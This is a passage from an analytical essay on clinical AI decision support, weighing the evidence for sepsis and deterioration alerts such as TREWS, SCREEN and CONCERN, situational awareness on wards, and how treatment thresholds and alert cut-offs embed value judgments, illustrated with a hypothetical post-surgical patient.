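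Johnson and colleagues also tell designers to repeat the analysis after every change, and their own work shows why. They tested the method in a 2013 competition in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. To save effort, Johnson's team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its own grip, and the script had removed the operator's chance to check it, so attempts kept failing. Letting the operator watch the script step by step did not help enough, because any failure still meant starting again. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. During the competition, the team ran 50 such scripts on the hose task. Half needed no intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered each time.

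The team won with 52 of a possible 60 points, against 39 for the runners-up. That is encouraging, but the result comes from one team using its own method, and the winners may simply have been better engineers. A doctor also can't always make up for a late diagnosis the way a robot's operator can retry a failed grasp.

### TREWS, a sepsis alert in daily use

The closest thing to a large test in medicine is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, a sepsis alert that Johns Hopkins University researchers put into use at a Maryland hospital in 2017. It uses machine learning to estimate each patient's risk from laboratory results, vital signs, notes and medical history. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes how staff use it. An icon appears beside the patient's name in the electronic record, with no pop-up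 or pager message. A nurse can screen the alert and escalate it. A doctor or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) can open a page showing the reasons for the alert and the state of treatment, then record whether the patient has sepsis.

Many of the requirements in Mr. Doyle's table have a counterpart here. The page puts a star beside the measurements that most influenced the risk score, which makes the software more observable. Doctors can confirm the alert, dismiss it or pause it until they know more, and they can order treatment from the same page.

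*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed that the system checked readings against fixed thresholds. The clinicians didn't regard their limited understanding as an obstacle. They had learned what to expect from TREWS by watching it with different patients, and from colleagues, published studies and meetings with the developers. In Johnson's terms, they wanted predictability and could get it without an explanation of the model's calculations. Interviews can't establish whether they predicted the system's behavior correctly.

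The clinicians all preferred TREWS to the rule-based alert it had replaced. Doctors could not direct the old alert, and one physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for a blood test even after a doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The clinicians described TREWS as a second pair of eyes that helped them decide whom to see next, while they kept responsibility for the diagnosis. They also valued what they could learn at the bedside because, as an emergency physician said, the system "can't help you with what it can't see."

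That reliance on the bedside affected when the alerts came. Developers of such systems usually try to warn as early as possible, but doctors tended to distrust a warning they couldn't check. After feedback from staff, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Mr. Doyle's fast pulse, fast breathing and mild fever might have produced no alert until his blood pressure fell or his kidney results worsened. The delay gave doctors something to verify, but it used up some of the time that early detection is supposed to save.

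The interviews covered one hospital, where the developers had met staff repeatedly and adjusted the system to suit them. Some clinicians still worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, or that regulators would use such systems to enforce standard treatment when a doctor disagreed. Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, who worked on all the TREWS studies described here, also have a financial interest in the results. They are entitled to revenue from the system through Bayesian Health, the company that sells it, which Saria founded.

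### Whether staff used it

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, analysed records from five hospitals between 2018 and 2020. By their criteria, 9,805 patients had sepsis, and TREWS flagged 82% of them. A doctor or advanced practice provider evaluated 89% of all alerts, whereas earlier decision-support systems typically got responses to between 6% and 45%. These clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

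The fuller figures in the 2021 preprint are less favorable. TREWS flagged 31,591 hospital visits, and about a quarter of them (8,033) met the study's criteria for sepsis. Providers confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only about half of those patients (5,388) met the criteria. In the other cases, either the criteria missed real sepsis or the provider agreed with a false alarm. Experts don't agree on how to identify sepsis from records, so it's unclear from these figures how often each happened. Confirming a false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and Henry and colleagues had no measure of over-prescription.

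Providers also mistakenly dismissed alerts for patients who had sepsis. They did so for 712 (29%) of the 2,463 such patients who were evaluated promptly and went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics. Dismissal was more likely in the evening and at night, for patients without the key symptoms, and for those who were severely ill in general. Staff were more likely to reject an alert when sepsis was hard to recognise, which is when an alert is most valuable.

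After adjustment for the patient's condition, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a provider confirmed the system's alert within three hours than when a provider dismissed it, confirmed it later or never responded.

Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, examined deaths among patients with sepsis after hospitals had introduced TREWS. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

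### What observational studies cannot establish

The TREWS study compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts got a different response. It had no group of similar patients treated without the software, so it can't show that TREWS cut sepsis deaths by nearly a fifth.

Prompt confirmation may be a sign of good care as well as a cause of it. A doctor who already suspects sepsis and intends to give antibiotics can open the page, confirm the alert and place the order in one sitting. Her patient counts as a case of fast treatment after confirmation, although she might have ordered the drug just as quickly without the alert. One comparison in the preprint avoids part of this problem by counting any evaluation within three hours, whether the provider confirmed or dismissed the alert. In that comparison, the reduction in time to antibiotics is 1.12 hours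 instead of 1.85. Even this smaller reduction may partly reflect more attentive doctors or quieter shifts.

The researchers could adjust for recorded information, including age, chronic illness and measured severity, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never charted. The software lacked the same kind of information about Mr. Doyle. The benefit would look larger than it was if patients with plainer signs of sepsis got both quicker confirmation and better care for other reasons, and smaller if doctors responded fastest to the patients who looked closest to death.

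A randomised trial deals with this by assigning alerts at random. Alternatively, a hospital can run the software silently in some wards, so that researchers know which patients there would have triggered an alert.

### Later studies of sepsis alerts

The largest recent trial did both. SCREEN, by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues, covered 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals and appeared in print in 2025. Its alert was much simpler than TREWS. It appeared when a patient had warning signs in two of three measures (breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state) within 12 hours. Wards began with silent alerts and switched to visible ones at randomly assigned times.

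After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts. The unadjusted death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, an appraisal of the trial. Wards switched only from silent to visible alerts, so patients with visible alerts were admitted later on average, and the COVID-19 pandemic was changing who was in hospital. On admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had a COVID-19 diagnosis, compared with 5.2% of those with silent alerts. Adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on whether it was done correctly.

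The trial also found possible harms. With visible alerts, more patients had a cardiac-arrest call (1.0% against 0.6%), more started kidney replacement therapy such as dialysis (4.5% against 3.6%), and slightly more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. Among patients who triggered an alert, 81% started new antibiotics during their ward stay when staff could see the alert, compared with 72% when they couldn't. But fewer patients picked up drug-resistant bacteria, which is hard to explain by overtreatment alone. SCREEN is the best evidence here that making an alert visible can save lives, but I don't consider the question settled.

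Smaller randomised trials mostly measured the speed of treatment. The 2026 review of internal medicine describes one in a Thai hospital, where a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The hospital was already quick, and the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In another trial, of 598 emergency patients, the software flagged possible sepsis and also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. That trial tested an alert together with an extra person to act on it, so these improvements can't be attributed to the software alone.

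Trials of this kind remain a minority. Of 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of emergency care, only three examined what happened in practice as well as diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy alone can mislead. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used rival to TREWS, reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when researchers limited it to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion. Such a model is least reliable when a nurse needs it to alert her to sepsis she hasn't noticed.

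Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes much of the difference between the Epic model and TREWS to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS. That is plausible, but the commentary accepts that the two systems also differed in training data, prediction target and institutional support. It also calls the TREWS outcome study a trial, although the study did not randomize patients.

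Feedback from a machine can improve clinicians' compliance with a care standard without clearly improving patient outcomes. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomised 66 emergency physicians in San Diego. When a patient was discharged, some of the physicians received feedback from a language model on whether they had followed the US government's sepsis care standard. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without. The largest difference was in a fluid requirement that is sensitive to how doctors document it, so some of the gain may come from better note-keeping. Deaths and intensive-care admissions did not differ significantly, but the study's 301 patients were too few to rule out a worthwhile effect.

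Adoption has gone ahead with these questions unresolved. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026 (HospiMedica, *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality*, 2026), and in September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare would pay extra for its use. The agency cleared it through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not generally require a trial showing that fewer patients die.

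Some hospitals have started to remove a dependency that TREWS left in place, patients' reliance on a busy nurse to call for help. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert for general deterioration that calls the hospital's rapid response team automatically. Fewer inpatients died after the alert was introduced, and the team received more calls. The finding is an association, with the same difficulties as the TREWS results. The response team also now depends on the software not to call it away from someone who needs it more.

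## The clinician's contribution to situational awareness

When software calls a response team directly, the team may arrive without knowing what the nurse at the bedside knows. That knowledge is part of situational awareness, which Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. *Situation Awareness* (Prineas, 2025), a review by an Australian anaesthetist, matches these levels to ordinary clinical work. Perception includes reading the chart, examining the patient and watching the monitors. Comprehension is a working diagnosis and its alternatives. Projection is a forecast made early enough to act on, and trainee anaesthetists learn to think "five minutes ahead of the vapour".

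For Mr. Doyle, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What software can get from the record | What only the bedside shows |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Fast pulse, fast breathing, mild fever, bowel surgery two days ago | His pain relief ran out an hour ago, he has just struggled back from the bathroom, and his skin colour and the feel of his belly |
| Comprehension | The readings fit sepsis | Pain and effort could explain the pulse and breathing, but not the fever |
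| Projection | An estimated risk that he will get worse | If pain and effort are the cause, his pulse should settle once he has rested and had pain relief |

The software can compare every reading since the operation, and it keeps monitoring Mr. Doyle when another patient needs help. But the nurse can check her projection that his pulse will slow after rest and pain relief. If it's still fast, her explanation was probably wrong.

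In practice the levels overlap. An experienced nurse may form a working diagnosis at first sight, and what she expects then affects what she notices. This usually makes her faster, but it can also stop her from correcting a mistake. Prineas describes fixation, in which a clinician under stress settles on one explanation and won't consider others. A nurse who has decided that Mr. Doyle is in pain may go on interpreting his readings as signs of pain all afternoon.

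Schulz and colleagues, whose analysis Prineas cites, found errors of awareness in 81.5% of 200 anaesthetic and critical-care incidents. Most were failures of perception or comprehension. The true share may be lower, because reviewers who know how a case ended can usually find a sign that somebody missed.

### Whether awareness belongs to a person or a ward

Individual awareness is what one person perceives, understands and expects. For groups, Prineas distinguishes team awareness, which is what each member needs to know for their own role, from shared awareness, which is what every member needs to know. Mr. Doyle's nurse needs to know when his next dose of pain relief is due, but the surgeon doesn't. Both need to know that he might have sepsis.

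Fioratou and colleagues proposed a third idea, distributed awareness, for anaesthesia. On their account, no single person has to hold all the knowledge about the patient, because some of it is in the monitors, the equipment and the clock, and in how people interact with them.

Researchers disagree about whether situational awareness is in somebody's head. John Flach argued that it exists only in the researcher's mind, as a label for what an observer sees. If he is right, blaming a nurse in an incident report for "losing situational awareness" redescribes the error without explaining it. Prineas partly agrees. He thinks conscious people cannot lose awareness, although their awareness may be inadequate for the task.

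The distributed account better explains what went wrong on Mr. Doyle's ward. The nurse knew about his pain, the software had his readings, and the surgeon might have known that the operation was difficult. Nobody misperceived anything, but the three pieces of information were never combined. Training the nurse to be more observant would not have helped, but a quick way to record his pain might have.

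The distributed account can also overstate awareness, because a fact can be somewhere in the system without being any use. Nurses write their concerns in comments throughout the electronic record, but other staff rarely look at them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021). It would be odd to call a ward aware of a warning that nobody has read. A person, or software with the authority to act, has to put the facts together before anyone can act on them.

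### Measuring awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, measures awareness in simulations. Researchers stop the scenario at random moments and ask participants brief questions about it. In a simulation of Mr. Doyle's case, they might ask for his latest breathing rate, the most likely cause of his fever, and how his blood pressure will probably change in the next hour. Each question tests one of Endsley's levels, and the researchers can check the answers against the scenario.

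Asking everyone the same questions also gives some indication of shared awareness, although a nurse and a doctor can agree and both be wrong. The method suits the view that awareness is in people's heads, since it scores what each participant can report. It would miss a ward that works well because the right number is on a screen when somebody needs it. It also can't be used during the care of a real patient, whose condition can't be paused while staff answer questions.

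A direct test of AI would run the same scenarios with and without the software and compare the scores. The evidence for CONCERN, an early-warning system designed to improve shared awareness, is less direct. Nurses and prescribers who used it thought it improved their awareness, but people can feel well informed and be mistaken. The developers announced in 2021 that a trial would test whether awareness increased, but *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reported deaths, length of stay and other clinical events as the outcomes. The trial therefore can't show whether staff understood their patients better or simply visited those marked with a red icon.

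### Turning a nurse's worry into a signal

In a systematic review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reported that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. Nurses may notice that a patient is paler, or that his blood pressure recovers more slowly after they turn him. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, worried nurses may also check a patient more often than hospital policy requires and write more comments.

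CONCERN uses these changes as data. Its developers trained a machine-learning model on records from 217,166 hospital stays to recognise patterns that precede deterioration. Every hour, CONCERN gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon, which the team's nurses, doctors and other prescribers can see in their patient list.

Rossetti and colleagues' trial randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals to show the icon or to continue with usual care. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. Death rates were 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower and the risk of sepsis 7.5% lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as earlier rescue. Hospital stays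 were about 4% shorter, according to a corrected figure in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials by Yin, Li and colleagues (2026).

The mortality result is impressive, but it doesn't include every death because the analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event. If a patient developed sepsis or went to intensive care unexpectedly and then died, the death wasn't counted. CONCERN led to more intensive care transfers, which may have removed some deaths from the count.

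A rough calculation suggests this is at most part of the explanation. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for less than half of the 133 fewer deaths. But CONCERN may also have changed which patients went to intensive care, and the calculation can't allow for that.

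The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of these events. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, who would then drop out of the analysis. CONCERN may well save lives, but counting all deaths, including those of excluded patients, would better show how many.

Other randomised trials have not yet shown that predictive alerts reduce deaths. Yin and colleagues estimated that the odds of death with alerts were 1.22 times those with standard care, but the plausible range, from 0.61 to 2.31, includes both a large benefit and serious harm. Their estimate excludes CONCERN because that trial combined ordinary wards with intensive care.

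In one trial in the review, clinicians noticed which patients seemed sicker and tended to move them into beds where the risk display was switched on, so the two groups were no longer comparable.

Like the Epic sepsis model, CONCERN detects clinicians' suspicion, but CONCERN's developers intended this, so that one nurse's worry would reach the rest of the team. A red icon produced by a nurse's own extra readings adds little to what she knows, but it alerts a doctor who hasn't seen the patient that something may be wrong. False reassurance can spread in the same way. If Mr. Doyle's nurse puts his symptoms down to pain and takes no extra readings, his icon may stay green.

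### Testing for information the model lacks

CONCERN's results suggest that nurses' behaviour contains useful information, but they do not show whether a model could have found the same information elsewhere in the record. To test this, researchers can take patients whom a model cannot tell apart and see whether the clinician's judgment still predicts their outcomes. If it does, the clinician is using something the model lacks.

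*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts about the patient, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. A bad outcome meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to be readmitted within 30 days.

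| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Guidelines allow patients who score 0 or 1 to go home. Following that rule would have produced more correct decisions than the doctors made, but it would also have missed slightly more cases. A hospital that looked only at the share of correct decisions might conclude that the doctors added nothing.

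For the test, Alur and colleagues paired patients with identical values on all nine inputs. They repeatedly swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs and counted the errors each time. If the decisions contained no extra information, swapping them should not increase errors on average. The hypothesis being tested is *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*, meaning that once the inputs *X* are known, the doctor's decision *Ŷ* adds no information about the outcome *Y*.

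Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions would have made no difference in 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors admitted that patient in 42 of these pairs, so a swap would have added errors in those and removed them in the other two. Coin flips would pick the right patient at least 42 times out of 44 less than once in a billion attempts.

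Chance can't explain this result, but the doctors' decisions may have influenced the outcomes. A patient in hospital might have an urgent procedure for bleeding that would have stopped by itself at home, and the procedure would count as a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues point out two things that reduce this problem but don't remove it. A specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided whether to do a procedure, and the readmission data include patients who went home too soon.

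The test also compared the doctors with a score that uses only nine of the many inputs a hospital records. The score ignores blood thinners, for example, which can make bleeding worse. A doctor who asks about them may learn something that is missing from the record, or something that a better model could have looked up there. The pairing method can't easily distinguish these cases, because hardly any two patients would match on hundreds of inputs.

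### How a less accurate doctor can know more

A doctor can have more information than an algorithm and still make worse predictions. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome *Y* = *X* + *U* + noise, where the algorithm sees only *X* and the doctor sees both *X* and *U*. Their hypothetical doctor notices only whether each is positive or negative, so her estimate is sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + noise of her own. If *X* is 3 and *U* is 0.5, then, ignoring the noise, the right answer is 3.5, the algorithm estimates 3, and the doctor estimates 1 + 1 = 2.

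Factors unrelated to the patient also make a clinician's judgment less reliable. Alur and colleagues cite a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges gave longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. For clinicians, Prineas lists fatigue, stress and distraction among the things that impair judgment.

A second paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), loosened the requirement for identical patients. It grouped patients whom no model of a chosen type could usefully separate. A group *S* qualifies if |Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ α for every model *f* of that type. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is small, so within the group no such model's prediction, *f*(*X*), is more than weakly related to the outcome, *Y*.

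Simple decision trees, which use at most three yes-or-no questions about a patient, sorted the bleeding patients into seven groups. Doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups. But adding those decisions to the model reduced its average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

Their mathematics helps explain how both findings can be true. Within a group, using the doctor's decision is guaranteed to beat any model of the chosen type by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² minus 2α. Because the covariance is squared, the guaranteed improvement is small when the relationship is modest. With a covariance of 0.05, it is at most 0.01.

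It may therefore make more sense to ask for the doctor's judgment only where it helps most. One rule that Alur and colleagues examined left a single group of patients to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need admission, compared with 77.0% when doctors decided every case. But it caught only 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% minimum in guidelines, so Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real patients.

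A test of this kind can also detect skill rather than private information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), from the same line of research, compared how well radiologists and algorithms detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on chest X-rays. The radiologists were no more accurate on average, but they added information in a group that made up nearly 30% of patients. They had only the X-ray, so they must have seen something in it that the algorithms missed. A better algorithm could learn to detect that too, but no algorithm could tell from an X-ray that Mr. Doyle's pain relief has run out.

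### How far sensors can close the gap

More data could give the software some of the information the nurse has. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* reports that the FORSEE project in the Netherlands is testing an AI camera that monitors ward patients for early signs of deterioration. Most of these patients are recovering from open-heart surgery. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a London trial in which researchers plan to fit 200 patients with sensors that continuously measure pulse, breathing and oxygen, on wards where staff otherwise check every four to six hours.

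A camera might have recorded Mr. Doyle struggling back from the bathroom. Ambient recording, in which software transcribes bedside conversations, could have captured his complaint about the pain. A multimodal model, which can combine images, sound and text, could have analyzed both alongside his pulse, but someone would still have needed to examine his belly by hand to know how it felt.

It is uncertain whether the extra data save lives. In the review by Yin and colleagues, continuous monitoring had the most favourable mortality estimate, with odds of death 30% lower than under standard care. The plausible range ran from 64% lower to 29% higher, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a moderate harm.

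Sensors may not be the most useful addition. *Human-Centered Design and Iterative Refinement of Tools and Methods* describes a system for cancer outpatients that combined wearable sensors, patients' own reports and medical records. The reports and records best predicted unplanned treatment in the following week. Only 50 patients took part, but the result suggests that letting Mr. Doyle report his own pain would be an easy way to learn about it.

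Better monitoring could also reduce what nurses contribute. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025), in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, suggest that automated monitoring would let intensive-care nurses leave the bedside for a while without missing critical events. Nurses who feel tied to one bed all day would welcome this. But a nurse away from the bed can't notice that a patient looks paler, and CONCERN depends on nurses noticing such changes. Rossetti acknowledges in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

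## Who judges risk and decides on treatment

Better monitoring can improve the estimate of a patient's risk, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the record now includes everything the nurse knows, and the software puts Mr. Doyle's probability of sepsis at 20%. Whether that justifies antibiotics depends on how much they would help him if he has sepsis and how much they would harm him if he doesn't.

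### The treatment threshold

In 1975, the American physicians Pauker and Kassirer published a way to turn that comparison into a number. Their treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which doctors can expect treatment to do more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation, which starts by giving a value to each of four outcomes.

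| | Patient has sepsis | Patient doesn't have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | U1 | U2 |
| No antibiotics | U3 | U4 |

The net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is B = U1 − U3. The net harm of treating one who doesn't is H = U4 − U2. If the probability of sepsis is p, antibiotics have the higher expected value when

p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2 > p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

This rearranges to p × B > (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at the threshold:

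p* = H / (H + B)

Suppose that for Mr. Doyle B is 10 and H is 1 (only their ratio matters). The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the doctor should treat him if the software's estimate is 20%. Now suppose that an earlier course of antibiotics gave him a serious bowel infection, and that another unnecessary course would do him three times as much harm. With H at 3, the threshold rises to 3/13, or about 23%, so the doctor should wait, even though the software's estimate is still 20%.

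The second calculation keeps B at 10 for simplicity, but the extra harm would probably affect him even if he did have sepsis. That would cut B to 8 and raise the threshold to 3/11, or 27%.

This threshold applies only when no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) includes testing and uses two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests before deciding in between. The thresholds depend partly on how reliable and how risky the test is. In suspected sepsis, one risk of testing is the time it takes.

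The formula also needs a probability of disease, but some software instead predicts an event, such as a second blood clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula then counts the clot twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit of preventing it. They propose dividing the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. In an invented example, a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. A patient who considers a bleed and a clot equally bad should take it if his risk of a clot is above 2.5%. If he considers a bleed twice as bad, that threshold rises to 5%.

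Doctors have not used the threshold model widely, partly because its answers often look implausibly far from what they do in practice. Nobody can measure B and H precisely for Mr. Doyle, either. The model is more useful for showing what doctors disagree about, since two who accept the same 20% can still differ over H.

### Four reasons for a human decision

People who call the human role critical usually give one of four reasons: the values at stake belong to the patient, the data may lack context, the harm may be irreversible, or someone must be accountable for the choice. None of these reasons requires a clinician to approve every action, but the first does require hearing from the patient.

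B and H depend on what matters to Mr. Doyle, so a model that uses its own values may misjudge both. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and 12 language models 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. Each had two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. But in 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine of the ten times it was asked.

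One physician asked ten times might be just as consistent, and most of the models' priorities fell within the range of the physicians'. Chandak and colleagues worry more that a single model used everywhere would apply one set of priorities to every patient. Now, a patient gets the priorities of whichever doctor is on duty, which is hardly better for him unless the doctor asks what he wants. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), the Human Values Project, led by Isaac Kohane, who also worked on the dilemmas study, is testing whether developers can adjust models to local clinical values. Even a well-adjusted model would reflect a community's values, which may differ from Mr. Doyle's.

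Telling a model how to weigh errors may not make it weigh them that way. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had four models classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. Using three different wordings, they varied how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly as each kind of error became more serious. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a hospital should test whether a model follows such instructions before relying on it.

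Luo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, argue that people should keep final authority over such weights because they encode value judgments. That doesn't settle which people should have this authority. Mr. Doyle could say before his operation how much he fears another bowel infection, and software could apply his answer without a doctor's approval. This would respect his values more than a decision by a doctor who never asked him. Predicting his answer would not fully substitute for asking him. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that "digital twins", computer models of individual patients, do not respect patient autonomy.

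Missing context matters only when it could move the estimate across the threshold. If learning about Mr. Doyle's pain lowered his probability of sepsis from 20% to 12%, a doctor using the 9% threshold should still treat him. Missing context is therefore a reason for a person to review only the cases where an unrecorded fact could change the decision. Hospitals can write rules for finding many of these cases, but it is harder to write a rule for facts that nobody thought to list. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest in *Computer Says* that software display a "scope boundary" when a recommendation also depends on what only the patient can report.

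The risk of irreversible harm is a reason for care, but not always for waiting for a human, because delay can do irreversible harm too. A human check helps only if it happens in time and prevents more errors than it adds. That supports rules about which actions need approval and what happens if nobody responds. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the American College of Physicians similarly wants autonomous AI to be rare and limited to simple, low-risk decisions, always with a way to bring in a clinician.

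Luo and colleagues also appeal to accountability, but someone can be accountable for a decision without making it at the bedside. A medical director who lets software order blood tests under set criteria can answer for those criteria. Mr. Doyle is entitled to know why he did or didn't get the drug, and a doctor who approved an output she couldn't assess can't tell him. Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that such arrangements shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without reliably protecting patients.

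### The value judgment in an alert threshold

Human-set rules also contain value judgments, and a fixed alert threshold is the most common example. By the same formula, a hospital that acts on every probability above some cut-off is behaving as though B/H were (1 − cut-off)/cut-off. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* reports how one model for predicting falls in hospital performed at two cut-offs. The last column below gives this ratio for each cut-off, assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate.

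| Cut-off | Share of fallers flagged | Share of flagged patients who fell | Implied benefit of a correct alert, relative to the harm of a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | About 16% | 80.9% | 1 |
| 0.08 | 67.0% | 15.9% | 11.5 |

A hospital that keeps the neutral-looking default alert setting is still judging that preventing harm to a patient who would fall is worth no more than avoiding one unnecessary alert. Few nurses would agree with that judgment.

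The right cut-off also depends on what the alert triggers. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* describes a model that also uses a cut-off of 0.08, at which about one flagged patient in four has a recorded history of self-harm. If a flag prompts a doctor to ask one more question, a false alarm takes about 30 seconds and may reduce the patient's trust. If it triggers a formal psychiatric consultation, about three-quarters of those consultations would be for patients with no such history.

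The same applies to Mr. Doyle. An alert set at 15% that only brings a nurse to his bed does little harm if it is wrong. If the alert ordered antibiotics directly, he would get them at a 20% risk whether his own threshold for treatment was 9% or 23%.

Clinical teams sometimes choose the cut-off knowingly. In the programme described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, developers show the clinical team the number of alerts, the share of cases caught and the share of alerts that are correct at several settings, and the team picks a setting. Workload often influences the choice. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes an alert about opioid addiction in emergency departments. The project team accepted more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms, because staff were limited and too many alerts would tire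 them. The team kept separate rules, such as one based on recent treatment for an overdose, to catch some of the patients the model missed.

Counting staff workload when setting an alert's cut-off is reasonable, since a nurse who answers a false alarm leaves another patient waiting. But a short-staffed hospital will then set its alerts to miss more people, who have no say in the decision. The bioethicists Liao and Blumenthal-Barby, quoted in the University of Iowa's *Bioethics & Humanities Newsletter* (2026), describe every purchase or pilot of an AI tool as a governance decision, "just an unexamined one". Publishing the cut-off and the number of cases the hospital expects to miss would at least let others examine the decision.

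### When clinician and machine disagree

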